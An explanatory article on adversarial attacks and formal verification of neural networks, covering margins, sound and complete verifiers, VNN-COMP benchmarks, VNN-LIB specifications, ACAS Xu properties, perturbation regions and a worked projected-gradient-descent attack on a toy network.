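# Safety verification and adversarial attacks on neural networks: what each can and cannot establish

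## The question that attacks and verifiers both try to answer

Adversarial attacks and formal verification are two ways of checking how a neural network behaves on inputs outside its test set. Both start from a claim that the network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. An attack searches for an input that breaks the claim, while a verifier is a program that tries to prove that no such input exists. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, where the usual claim is that small changes to an image's pixels leave its label unchanged. Researchers have also made claims of the same form about collision avoidance, power systems and robot controllers.

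### Scores and margins

A feed-forward neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies each value from the layer before by a number (a weight), sums the results and adds another number (the bias). In the hidden layers, which lie between input and output, the neuron then applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. One of the most popular is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. In the notation of *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), a hidden neuron with incoming values v₁, …, vₙ computes u = b + w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ and passes on ReLU(u). The weights and biases are chosen during training and stay fixed afterwards, so the trained network is an ordinary mathematical function.

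The last layer has no ReLU. In a classifier, it outputs one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so a positive margin means a correct label. If a network gives a photograph of a cat the scores 4.1 for "cat", 3.0 for "dog" and −1 for "fox", the margin is 1.1. If the photograph showed a dog, the same scores would give a margin of −1.1.

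### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that an invisible change to the pixels of a correctly labelled photograph can make a classifier mislabel it, even if the classifier does well on new photographs. They took an image x and a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give x + r the wrong label while keeping every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they approximated it by using a standard numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label, which is lower when the network gives that label a higher score. They adjusted the weighting until the network gave the wrong label.

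"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) showed that almost imperceptible changes to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. The method worked on every network and image tested. In one demonstration, it made AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, label a varied set of photographs "ostrich". The paper named the altered inputs adversarial examples.

Random changes to an input are far less likely to cause errors than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the digits were hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about sixteen times smaller reduced it to 0%. They suggest that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" of the input space, close to ordinary images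 but very hard to find by random sampling. Testing a network only with random noise may therefore make it seem far more robust to adversarial changes than it is.

The examples also partly carry over from one network to another. The team split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained one network on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the team enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the figure rose to 43%, while random noise of that size still caused errors less than 3% of the time. So the effect is not an accident of one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers, have the same problem, so it is not limited to deep networks either.

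The 2013 paper also contains an early version of the opposite kind of evidence, a way to prove that no adversarial examples exist. For each layer of AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on how much the layer can stretch a change in its input. With a bound of 10, two inputs one unit apart produce outputs at most ten units apart. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a bound for the whole network, and if that number is small enough, no small change to an image can move the scores far enough to flip the label. AlexNet's eight bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is roughly 790,000 even without the normalisation layers, which is too large to rule out much. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not show that adversarial examples exist.

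### One claim, approached from two sides

Written as a formula, the claim is

**for all x in the region: margin(x) > 0**

where the region (or perturbation set) is the set of inputs that the claim covers. A common choice is every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small radius ε. An input in the region with a margin of zero or less is a counterexample, and for a classifier that is what an adversarial example is. The definition says nothing about who produced the input. As Huang and colleagues remark, the name "adversarial" is historical, and no adversary need be involved.

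The formula applies to more than image classification. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on one of the leading verifiers, states it as F(x) > 0 for all x in a box. F may be a classifier's margin or a stability condition for a machine run by a neural controller.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reduces the claim to whether the lowest margin anywhere in the region is above zero. Every input an attack tries gives an upper bound on that minimum, because the margin at any one input is at least as high as the lowest margin in the region. The attack keeps moving to inputs where the margin is lower, and if it reaches a margin of zero or less, the claim is false. A verifier computes a lower bound, a value that the margin provably cannot go below anywhere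 in the region. If that bound is above zero, the claim is true. When the lowest margin found so far is 0.3 and the best proven lower bound is −0.5, the true minimum could be on either side of zero, so it is still unknown whether the claim holds.

### Why nobody simply tries every input

Digital images have finitely many possible pixel values, so in principle one could run the network on every image in the region, but there are far too many to check. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If each value can move by at most 2 steps in either direction, it has at most five options, and the region contains up to 5³⁰⁷² images, or about 10²¹⁴⁷. A computer that had checked a billion billion images every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska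 and colleagues, 2016) presents DLV, a verifier that does rely on a finite search, but calls exploring the region in unit steps "impractical". Most verifiers treat pixel values as real numbers, which makes the number of inputs in the region infinite.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

A toy network makes all this concrete. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden neurons, which compute

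z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂

before the ReLU. There are two classes. The correct class always scores 1, and the other scores ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂), which gives

margin = 1 − ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂).

The input to test is (0, 0), where the margin is 1. The region is the square in which neither x₁ nor x₂ moves by more than ε. At its four corners the values are:

| x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
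| ε | ε | 2ε | 0 | 1 − 2ε |
| ε | −ε | 0 | 2ε | 1 − 2ε |
| −ε | ε | 0 | −2ε | 1 |
| −ε | −ε | −2ε | 0 | 1 |

No other input in the square gives a lower margin. If z₁ and z₂ are both positive, the two ReLUs add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2ε. If only one is positive, the sum is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, again at most 2ε. If neither is positive, the sum is zero. So the lowest margin is 1 − 2ε, and the claim is true for every ε below 0.5 and false for every ε from 0.5 up. At ε = 0.5, the two classes tie at the corner (0.5, 0.5), which violates the claim because the margin must be above zero. *SoundnessBench* (2024), a collection of test problems for verifiers, also counts a tie as a violation, though some definitions of robustness allow ties.

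Checking corners is enough here because this margin only subtracts ReLUs, and a function of that shape takes its lowest value over a square at a corner. Networks in general both add and subtract ReLUs, so their margins can be lowest elsewhere. For example, on the interval from −1 to 1, the margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 has its minimum of −0.5 at x = 0, and checking only the two ends would miss this failure. Checking every corner is also impractical for that 32 by 32 image, because the region around it has 2³⁰⁷² corners.

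### Verified, falsified, undecided

There are three possible verdicts on a claim. "Verified" means that a proof rules out every counterexample. "Falsified" means that somebody has found one. "Undecided" means neither, either because the method ran out of time or because it finished with a lower bound too loose to settle the claim. The verifier that Li and colleagues describe uses the same three verdicts but calls the last one "unknown".

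A failed attack counts as "undecided", however long it ran. On the toy network with ε = 0.6, the claim is false, and the counterexamples fill about 9% of the square. An attack that tried ten random inputs would still miss all of them about two times in five. Its failure would show only that those ten inputs are not counterexamples. In their survey, Huang and colleagues distinguish verification from testing and attacks on the same basis, requiring verification to come with a provable guarantee.

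Two properties describe how reliable a verifier is. It is sound if it never returns "verified" when a counterexample exists, and complete if, given enough time, it decides every case. Definitions vary slightly. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a method complete if it recognises every true property as true. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires a complete method to find a counterexample for every false property, in finite time, and requires a sound method's counterexamples to be genuine as well as its proofs valid. Neither property is worth much alone, since a program that always returns "undecided" is sound, and one that always returns "verified" recognises every true property.

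According to Melis and colleagues, the running time of complete verifiers can grow exponentially in the worst case, while incomplete verifiers compute approximate bounds. With a time limit, a complete verifier leaves cases undecided too.

### Robust accuracy, from above and below

Researchers usually want to know a network's robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly throughout their regions, rather than its behavior around a single image. Each input gives a separate claim of the kind above. Researchers usually can't measure this share directly, but they can use attacks and verifiers to find upper and lower bounds on it.

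Run an attack on each test input and count the survivors, meaning the inputs that the network labels correctly and for which the attack finds no counterexample. Their share is the empirical robust accuracy. Every truly robust input is among the survivors, because there is no counterexample for the attack to find. Some fragile inputs may be there too, because the attack missed theirs. The figure can therefore be too high but never too low. Now run a sound verifier and count the inputs that it proves robust. Their share is the certified accuracy. Every one of them is truly robust, though the verifier may have failed to prove others that are, so this figure can be too low but never too high:

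certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

Suppose a network labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack finds counterexamples for 200 of those, and a verifier proves 450 of the remaining 600 robust. Robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%, with 150 images undecided. A better attack can only lower the upper bound, and a better verifier can only raise the lower bound. An attack that does nothing would give an upper bound of 80%, which is valid, so interpreting any reported upper bound requires knowing how strong the attack was. The lower bound depends on the verifier being sound, because if even one image is wrongly verified, the certified figure may be too high.

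The size of the gap also depends on how the network was trained. Adversarial training uses adversarial examples found by an attack, which amounts to minimising a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. Melis and colleagues report that adversarial training often yields better accuracy and better resistance to attacks, but the resulting networks are generally hard to verify. Certified training yields networks that are easier to verify, but often have lower ordinary accuracy. A low certified accuracy may therefore mean that the network is fragile, or that it is robust but hard to verify.

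### VNN-COMP

Much of the evidence on what verifiers can do comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, on a shared set of problems called instances. Each instance consists of one network, one specification (the region and the condition on the outputs) and one time limit. The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, 2026).

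The entrants include both an incomplete tool and an unsound one. SuperSimple, which is deliberately minimal, tries an attack and then one round of bounding, and returns "unknown" if neither settles the question. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and searches for their extremes, and may report that a property holds if the extremes it found stay within the limits. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since a worse output may lie between the samples.

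The fuller tools commonly attack first, then bound, then split. An attack takes little compute, and if it finds a counterexample, no proof is needed. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University that came fifth in 2026, first searches a fixed number of simulated inputs for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes the possible outputs, loosely at first and then more exactly. According to its entry, α,β-CROWN, the winner and the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues, computes a lower bound for the whole region. If that bound is not above zero, it splits the problem into smaller ones and bounds each.

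## How to write the specification

A specification consists of a region of inputs and a condition the network should meet on them, and attacks and verifiers test only that condition within that region. A proof that no small change to the pixels alters a label does not show that the label stays the same when the photograph is rotated. A counterexample reveals a fault in the network only if the network ought to meet the condition. Someone has to choose the region and the condition, and the tools do not check that choice.

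### Stating the claim as a search for counterexamples

Verification tools take the negation of the claim, which describes the inputs that would break it. Under the VNN-COMP rules that Ladner and colleagues set out, a tool returns "sat" (satisfiable) if such an input exists, so the verdict is "falsified", and "unsat" if none exists, so the verdict is "verified".

For the toy network of the previous section, take the square with ε = 0.4. In VNN-LIB, the language that VNN-COMP uses for specifications, the heart of the query looks like this:

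```
(assert (>= X0 -0.4))
(assert (<= X0 0.4))
(assert (>= X1 -0.4))
(assert (<= X1 0.4))
(assert (<= Y0 Y1))
```

X0 and X1 are the two inputs, Y0 is the score of the correct class and Y1 the score of the other. The first four lines give the region. The comparison sign comes before the values it compares, so the fifth line means Y0 ≤ Y1, which negates the condition. The lowest margin in this square is 0.2, so no input satisfies all five lines and the right answer is "unsat". With 0.6 in place of 0.4, the input (0.6, 0.6) gives scores of 1 and 1.2, and the right answer is "sat".

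The negation is easy to get wrong when there are more than two classes. For a photograph of a cat, the claim is that "cat" outscores both "dog" and "fox". A counterexample is an image on which "dog" *or* "fox" scores at least as high as "cat". Writing "and" instead limits the search to images on which both do. Scores of 3 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and −1 for "fox" are a mistake but don't meet that condition, so a sound verifier could return "unsat" for a network that makes this mistake. Swapped bounds are worse because they make the input region empty, so every network passes. This happens, for example, if a pixel must be at least 0.4 and at most −0.4.

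### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB assumes one network with one input and one output. It also has no formally defined syntax, and different tools came to accept incompatible variants of it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticised the format as too weak to express many specifications users want to write. Version 2.0 was released in 2026 in response to such complaints.

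The limits of VNN-LIB 1.0 forced people to change the network to state some properties. One VNN-COMP benchmark is for a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and its condition relates the output to the input. Version 1.0 could not state this, so the benchmark's developers added a connection that carries the input values through to the output. Researchers who wanted to compare two networks first merged them into one file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that a tool then cannot share bounds between the two networks, and that the merged file is not the one deployed.

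A query in the new version begins by declaring each network, with the name, numeric type and shape of its inputs and outputs. A network can have several of each, for example an image and its metadata as inputs, and an object's position and class scores as outputs. The query can also constrain values inside the network. It can declare two copies of one network, or two networks that share a structure but have different weights, such as an original network and a version with its weights rounded to save memory. Checking that an output never falls when an input rises requires two copies. The query gives the second copy a higher input than the first, and the verifier searches for a case in which the second copy's output is lower.

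Ladner and colleagues write that version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints and that version 2.0 supports nonlinear operations, but Roy and colleagues write that both versions provide the same operations. Perhaps the operations available in version 1.0 depended on the tool, given its loose syntax. Version 2.0 has addition, subtraction and multiplication, but no sine or cosine. The physical constraints of power grids contain both, so a benchmark on power grids still has to build them into the network.

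Version 2.0 also requires users to choose the type of number in a query. Networks normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, while many verifiers reason about exact real numbers. By choosing the type "real", the user explicitly allows this and accepts that rounding may make the verifier's answer wrong for the network as it runs.

All 24 benchmarks in the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 came in both versions, and four in the extended track came only in the new one. Tools handled most of the new files and fell back to version 1.0 when a file used something they did not support.

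### Ranges of physical quantities

The best-known specifications in the field concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes, which raised concern about the limited memory of certified avionics hardware. As an alternative, researchers trained neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name, used these networks as its case study.

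Seven quantities describe an encounter. Five are inputs to the network: the distance to the intruder (ρ), the angle to the intruder measured from the aircraft's own heading (θ), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own (ψ), and the two speeds (v_own and v_int). The other two are the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, for which the developers chose nine values. They trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Every network has 300 ReLU neurons and five outputs, one score per piece of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score, whereas the classifiers above choose the class with the highest.

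*Reluplex* lists ten properties. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network does not advise "clear of conflict". As a formula, with distances in feet, angles in radians and speeds in feet per second:

**for all inputs with 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960: score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores**

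A relative heading of 3.10 is almost π, so the aircraft fly nearly head-on. A counterexample is an input in these ranges for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than each of the four turns, so the negation here is a conjunction. Reluplex proved the property on all 42 networks tested.

An engineer can easily understand ranges like these and see their limits. They cover a whole class of situations instead of only the inputs near one recorded input. At the stated speeds, the two aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, so the proof covers only the last moment before they meet. An intruder 3,000 feet away lies outside the region. Specifying a region this way also requires each input to have a meaning of its own, which a single pixel does not.

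A specification can be precise and still require the wrong behaviour. The second property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the highest score, which marks the worst option, when the intruder is far away and much slower. The verifier found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks tested. The researchers later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant. The eighth property also failed, but its counterexample exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown this disagreement, and the developers planned to remove it by retraining. The verifier returned "sat" for both properties, so people who knew the system had to decide whether to change the network or the specification.

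The scope of a property can also change as others reuse it. The original 2017 paper excluded three networks from the third property and nine from the second. VNN-COMP follows later work by the same team and checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. Six other properties each apply to a single network, for a total of 186 instances. A counterexample in one of the added cases violates a requirement that the 2017 paper did not place on that network.

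### Balls around a test input

For images, the usual region is a ball, meaning all inputs within some distance of a test image. The distance can be the largest change to any one pixel value (L∞) or the square root of the sum of the squared changes (L2). An L∞ ball is a box, so you can specify it in a query with a lower and an upper bound on each pixel value.

L∞ and L2 distances allow different changes. In a small colour image with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, moving every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ distance of about 0.03 and an L2 distance of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 under both. An L2 ball of radius 1 therefore includes the single-value change but excludes the small change to every value, while an L∞ ball of radius 8/255 does the opposite. L∞ suits sensor noise that changes every pixel slightly, and L2 suits changes with a limited total size,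 wherever they occur.

Balls are popular mainly because they are easy to specify. Choosing one radius turns a labelled test set into thousands of specifications, and groups that use the same radius can compare results. VNN-COMP 2026 has instances from two sets of small colour photographs, with L∞ radii of 1/255 on TinyImageNet and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

A ball does not specify the correct answer for the inputs in it. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, the 2016 paper on the verifier DLV, Huang and colleagues observe that image classification has no formal specification in the usual sense, because ideally a classifier should give the label that a person would give, and nobody can write that down as a formula. They therefore assume that the user supplies a region in which a person could not tell the images apart, so that every image in it has the same true class. The user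 also chooses the kinds of change to consider, such as scratches or a different camera angle. DLV then checks whether the network's label stays the same throughout the region. The proof relies on the user's assumption that the label should stay the same.

No useful classifier gives the same label to every pair of inputs within ε of each other, so a specification can't use that rule to avoid choosing regions. If you move from an image labelled "cat" to one labelled "dog" in steps shorter than ε, the label must change at some step, and the two images on either side of that step break the rule. Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepSafe* that the rule fails at legitimate boundaries between classes. A more workable rule limits how much the scores may differ between nearby inputs but allows the label to change.

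*DeepSafe* instead takes its regions from labelled data. It sorts the inputs into as many groups of neighbouring points as there are labels, then keeps splitting any group that contains more than one label until every group has a single label. Each group gives a candidate region, with a centre and a radius, which a verifier checks. The size of each region depends on the data, so a tight cluster near another class gets a small region. The method still assumes that the unlabelled points between the labelled ones share their class, and Gopinath and colleagues note that the edges of a cluster may lie where data are sparse and labels may differ.

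A specification can use a weaker, "targeted" output condition, which rules out one particular wrong label at a time. For example, we might have to prove that a car's vision system never mistakes a green light for red, while mistaking green for yellow is tolerable.

The radius can matter as much as the shape. On one ACAS Xu network, *Reluplex* tested five arbitrary inputs at five radii each. It proved robustness around one input at 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05, while around another input it proved robustness even at 0.1. The paper concludes that acceptable radii will have to be set for each input individually. Most image benchmarks still use one radius for a whole test set.

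### When the correct answer changes inside the region

If the radius is too large, the ball contains inputs that belong to another class, and a network that keeps the same label throughout the ball misclassifies them. For example, if pixel values range from 0 to 1, a uniform grey image with every value at 0.5 is within an L∞ distance of 0.5 of every possible image. A network therefore cannot both classify a 3 and a 5 correctly and be robust around each at radius 0.5, because the grey image lies in both balls and the network can give it only one label.

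Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the problem also occurs at smaller radii that researchers had actually used. They looked for inputs changed in a way that alters the true label but not the network's label, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, and called them invariance-based adversarial examples.

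Their procedure uses MNIST's handwritten digits and does not depend on any network. Starting from a test image, say an 8, it searches the digits of other classes, rotates and shifts them slightly, and picks the one closest to the starting image. It then moves the 8 towards that digit as far as the L∞ radius allows. The team produced 100 such images at each of two radii, and one member also edited 50 test images by hand under the same limits. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with unmodified digits. An attempt counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original.

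| L∞ radius | Method | Images with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | automatic | 21% |
| 0.3 | by hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | automatic | 37% |
| 0.4 | by hand | 88% |

On the unmodified digits, people almost never disagreed: all of them gave the same label to 98 of 100 images.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network whose developers had proved an accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatic images at that radius, the network gave the original test label 96% of the time, as expected from the proof. But it matched the labels people now gave for only 63% of those images and 12% of the hand-made ones. Tramèr and colleagues stress that the proof is mathematically correct. For each image it covers, it guarantees that the network gives the original label to every image within the radius, including any that people read as a different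 digit, so the network is wrong on those.

The hand-made images are a worst case, because a person made them to cross the line between two digits. But more than a third of the automatic ones also crossed it, which is enough for the main point. Training for robustness made networks agree with people less often. On the successful automatic images at radius 0.3, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and one adversarially trained for that radius never did. These percentages are rough because they rest on about twenty images, but the team found the same tendency when it trained a series of networks with increasing radii.

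Digits are unusual in that researchers can make networks robust at such large radii. The achievable radii are smaller for photographs, but the same conflict exists. In one pair of examples from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, Tramèr and colleagues changed a goldfinch into a pineapple, then added invisible random noise of the same L2 size to the original. A network should change its label after the first change and keep it after the second, but no L2 radius separates the two. In general, a ball works perfectly only if every image of the same class is nearer than every image of another class. A distance with that property would solve the classification problem, because we could label any new image by its nearest labelled neighbour.

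For CIFAR-10, they cite work in which L∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers. The largest CIFAR-10 radius in the VNN-COMP benchmark above is 8/255, about a third of that. A small radius makes it more plausible that all images in the ball share a class, but nobody has checked this image by image.

### Changes that a ball leaves out

Small balls, by contrast, leave out images that any person would read the same way. If a crisp white digit on a black background shifts sideways by one pixel, some values along its edges jump from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance is then 1, so the shifted digit lies outside every ball that anyone would use. A network can therefore be proved robust around every test image and still fail when the camera moves.

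One remedy is to put an image-generating network in front of the network under test, so that the region can follow the change of interest. One VNN-COMP benchmark does this with handwritten digits slanted by a shearing distortion. The generator takes a digit and a short code for the distortion, and passes the slanted digit to the classifier. The region is a ball of codes around a typical distortion. Even a small ball can cover images whose pixel values differ greatly.

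Another benchmark, cGAN, uses a generator instead of a starting image. The generator receives a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The specification confines the five inputs to small ranges and requires the estimate to stay within a slightly wider range around the requested distance.

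The proof then covers only images that the generator can produce. In cGAN, the answer that counts as correct also depends on the generator. If the generator is given a distance of 10 metres but draws a vehicle at 20, and the second network reads the picture as 10, the property holds although the reading is wrong.

MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, uses geometry instead of a learned generator. Its dataset contains dense three-dimensional point clouds of rooms, which can be used to compute what a camera would see from any position. The task is to recognise an object, out of 20 classes, while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another. The radii are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres for movement and 2.5e-4 degrees for rotation. At that radius, it would take 500 regions end to end to cover one centimetre of movement along the axis.

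The specification bounds the pixel values rather than the camera position. The developers computed the images for all positions within the radius and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The region is the box between these bounds, which contains all the real views but also images the camera never sees. For example, if one pixel brightens from 0.2 to 0.3 as the camera moves while another darkens from 0.8 to 0.7, the box also contains the image in which the first is 0.3 and the second is still 0.8. A proof for the box is valid for all the real views, but the extra images make a proof harder to obtain, and a counterexample may be one of these images.

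### Boxes around sentences

This problem is much more severe for text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can. Verification of language classifiers therefore usually starts from the embedding, which is a list of numbers that a large language model produces from each sentence. A small network then classifies the embedding.

The benchmark safeNLP uses two sets of sentences. In one, the classifier must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and in the other it must recognise medical queries for which a chatbot's advice could be harmful. For each relevant sentence, the developers generated variants with the same meaning by altering characters and words and by rephrasing it with a language model. They embedded all the variants as points with 30 coordinates and took the smallest box containing them. The property to verify is that the classifier, which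 has 128 hidden neurons, assigns every point in the box to the right class. VNN-COMP uses 1,080 such boxes.

The advantages are that a region now represents a meaning instead of a distance, and that 30 inputs are few. The drawback is that most of the box has no known connection to any sentence. *NLP Verification* (2024), which lays out the method behind the benchmark, describes the ideal shape as the convex hull of the points, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, and treats boxes as a simpler substitute. In 30 dimensions, 30 or fewer points always lie in a flat slice with no volume, just as two points in a plane span only a line. So if a sentence has fewer than 30 variants, almost all of its box lies outside the hull. Even inside the hull, only isolated points are embeddings of real sentences.

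A similar objection applies to pixels, since a verifier may return values that fall between the 256 levels of a digital image. But rounding changes each pixel value by at most half a level, so such a counterexample is at least close to an image that could exist. Nothing comparable is known for embeddings. A "sat" verdict on a safeNLP box may come from a list of numbers that no typed sentence produces, so anyone who wants to know whether the classifier has a usable weakness still has to look for a sentence near those numbers.

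The box may also leave out a paraphrase that the generator did not produce, in which case the proof does not cover it. It may also include a sentence with a different meaning. Whether either happens depends on the language model that computes the embeddings, which is not part of the verified network. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier tool from the same line of work, tries to make the boxes fit better by rotating them to follow the points, grouping similar sentences and reducing the number of dimensions. It then retrains the classifier on the refined regions.

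## How to search for a counterexample

Attacking a network takes the least computation of any way to test a specification, because running the network once on a suspected counterexample is enough to check it. The practice is older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) begins its history of the practice with spammers who added characters to their emails to get past filters.

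Szegedy and colleagues define an attack as a search for the smallest change that alters the label. When a specification fixes the region in advance, the attacker instead searches that region for the input with the lowest margin. White-box attacks use the network's weights, while black-box attacks use only its outputs. People who check their own network have the weights, so they usually start with a white-box attack.

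### Projected gradient descent

The usual white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made the standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It needs a loss, meaning a number that rises as the network comes closer to breaking the condition. The simplest loss is the margin with its sign reversed. The gradient of the loss lists, for each input value, how quickly the loss rises as that value increases. For an L∞ region around a test input x, the attack runs as follows:

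1. Choose a starting point x₀, either x itself or a random point in the region.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Raise each input value by a fixed step α if its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α if the entry is negative.
4. If a value has left the region, set it to the nearest value inside.
5. If the new point breaks the condition, stop and report it. Otherwise return to step 2 until the steps run out.

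As a formula:

**xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))**

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, sign turns each entry into +1, 0 or −1, and clip performs step 4. For images, clip also keeps each pixel within its valid range.

In an L∞ region, the attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a gradient of (0.001, −3) produces the step (α, −α). Each value can move by up to ε regardless of how far the others move, so even a value with little influence should move as far as it can in the helpful direction. An L2 region limits the total change, so there the attack follows the gradient, scaled to length α, and pulls any point that leaves the ball back towards the centre.

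*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had already introduced a one-step version, which starts at x and moves every value by the full ε at once. Yuan and colleagues note that attacks with many steps usually perform better but take longer, and that a single step may be the only practical option in computationally heavy tasks such as reinforcement learning.

### PGD on the toy network

The network from the first section has margin 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At ε = 0.6 the claim is false because (0.6, 0) is a counterexample with margin −0.2. If the loss is the negative of the margin, its gradient is (2, 0) where both hidden neurons have positive inputs, (1, 1) where only the first does, (1, −1) where only the second does, and (0, 0) where neither does.

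Take α = 0.2 and start at (0.2, 0). Both neurons have positive inputs, so the attack moves to (0.4, 0), where the margin is 0.2, and then to (0.6, 0), where it is −0.2. A start at (−0.3, 0.4) takes longer, because at first only one neuron is active:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 |

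From the second step on, x₂ would pass 0.6 and the clipping holds it there.

The attack never moves if it starts from the test input (0, 0), the obvious choice. Both neurons receive exactly zero, where the ReLU has a kink and no well-defined slope. The common software libraries use a slope of zero there, so the gradient is (0, 0).

Random starts avoid this point but can still land in a flat area. Wherever x₁ is below −|x₂|, both neurons output zero and the margin is 1, so small moves don't change it. This area is a triangle that covers a quarter of the square. A start anywhere else leads to a counterexample within about six steps. One random start therefore fails with probability 1/4, and ten all fail with probability (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Without gradient steps, ten random inputs all fail with probability two in five.

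We can calculate the one-in-a-million figure only because the network is small enough to work out on paper. If the flat area covered 99% of the region instead of 25%, ten random starts would all fail about 90% of the time, and the attack's output after ten failures would be the same in both cases. For a real network, nobody knows what share of starts lead to a counterexample, so we cannot turn a run of failures into a probability that the claim is true.

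### Loss, step size, steps and restarts

The choice of loss can determine whether an attack moves at all. Many attacks use cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimise in training, which falls as the network assigns more probability to the correct class. Its gradient also shrinks as the network becomes more confident. If the correct class in a two-class network scores 20 higher than the wrong one, the wrong class gets a probability of about two in a billion. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1, and the computed gradient is zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 can therefore stop such an attack without changing any label.

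Defensive distillation, a training method that left networks with very large scores, reduced the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then used losses based directly on the scores and succeeded on every input they tried, with or without the defence.

Other output conditions need a different loss. For example, a counterexample to the third ACAS Xu property must satisfy four inequalities at once. If the loss rewarded satisfying just one, the search would stop too early, so a sensible loss measures how far the most violated inequality is from holding.

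The step size α has to suit the region. On the toy network, ten steps of α = 0.01 from (0.2, 0) take the attack only to (0.3, 0), where the margin is still 0.4. Steps can also be too long. On the interval from −1 to 1, the one-input margin ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 is negative for every x between −0.5 and 0.5. Starting at 0.8 with α = 2, the attack moves to −1, then alternates between 1 and −1 and never reaches that interval. With α = 0.5, it finds a counterexample at 0.3 on the first step.

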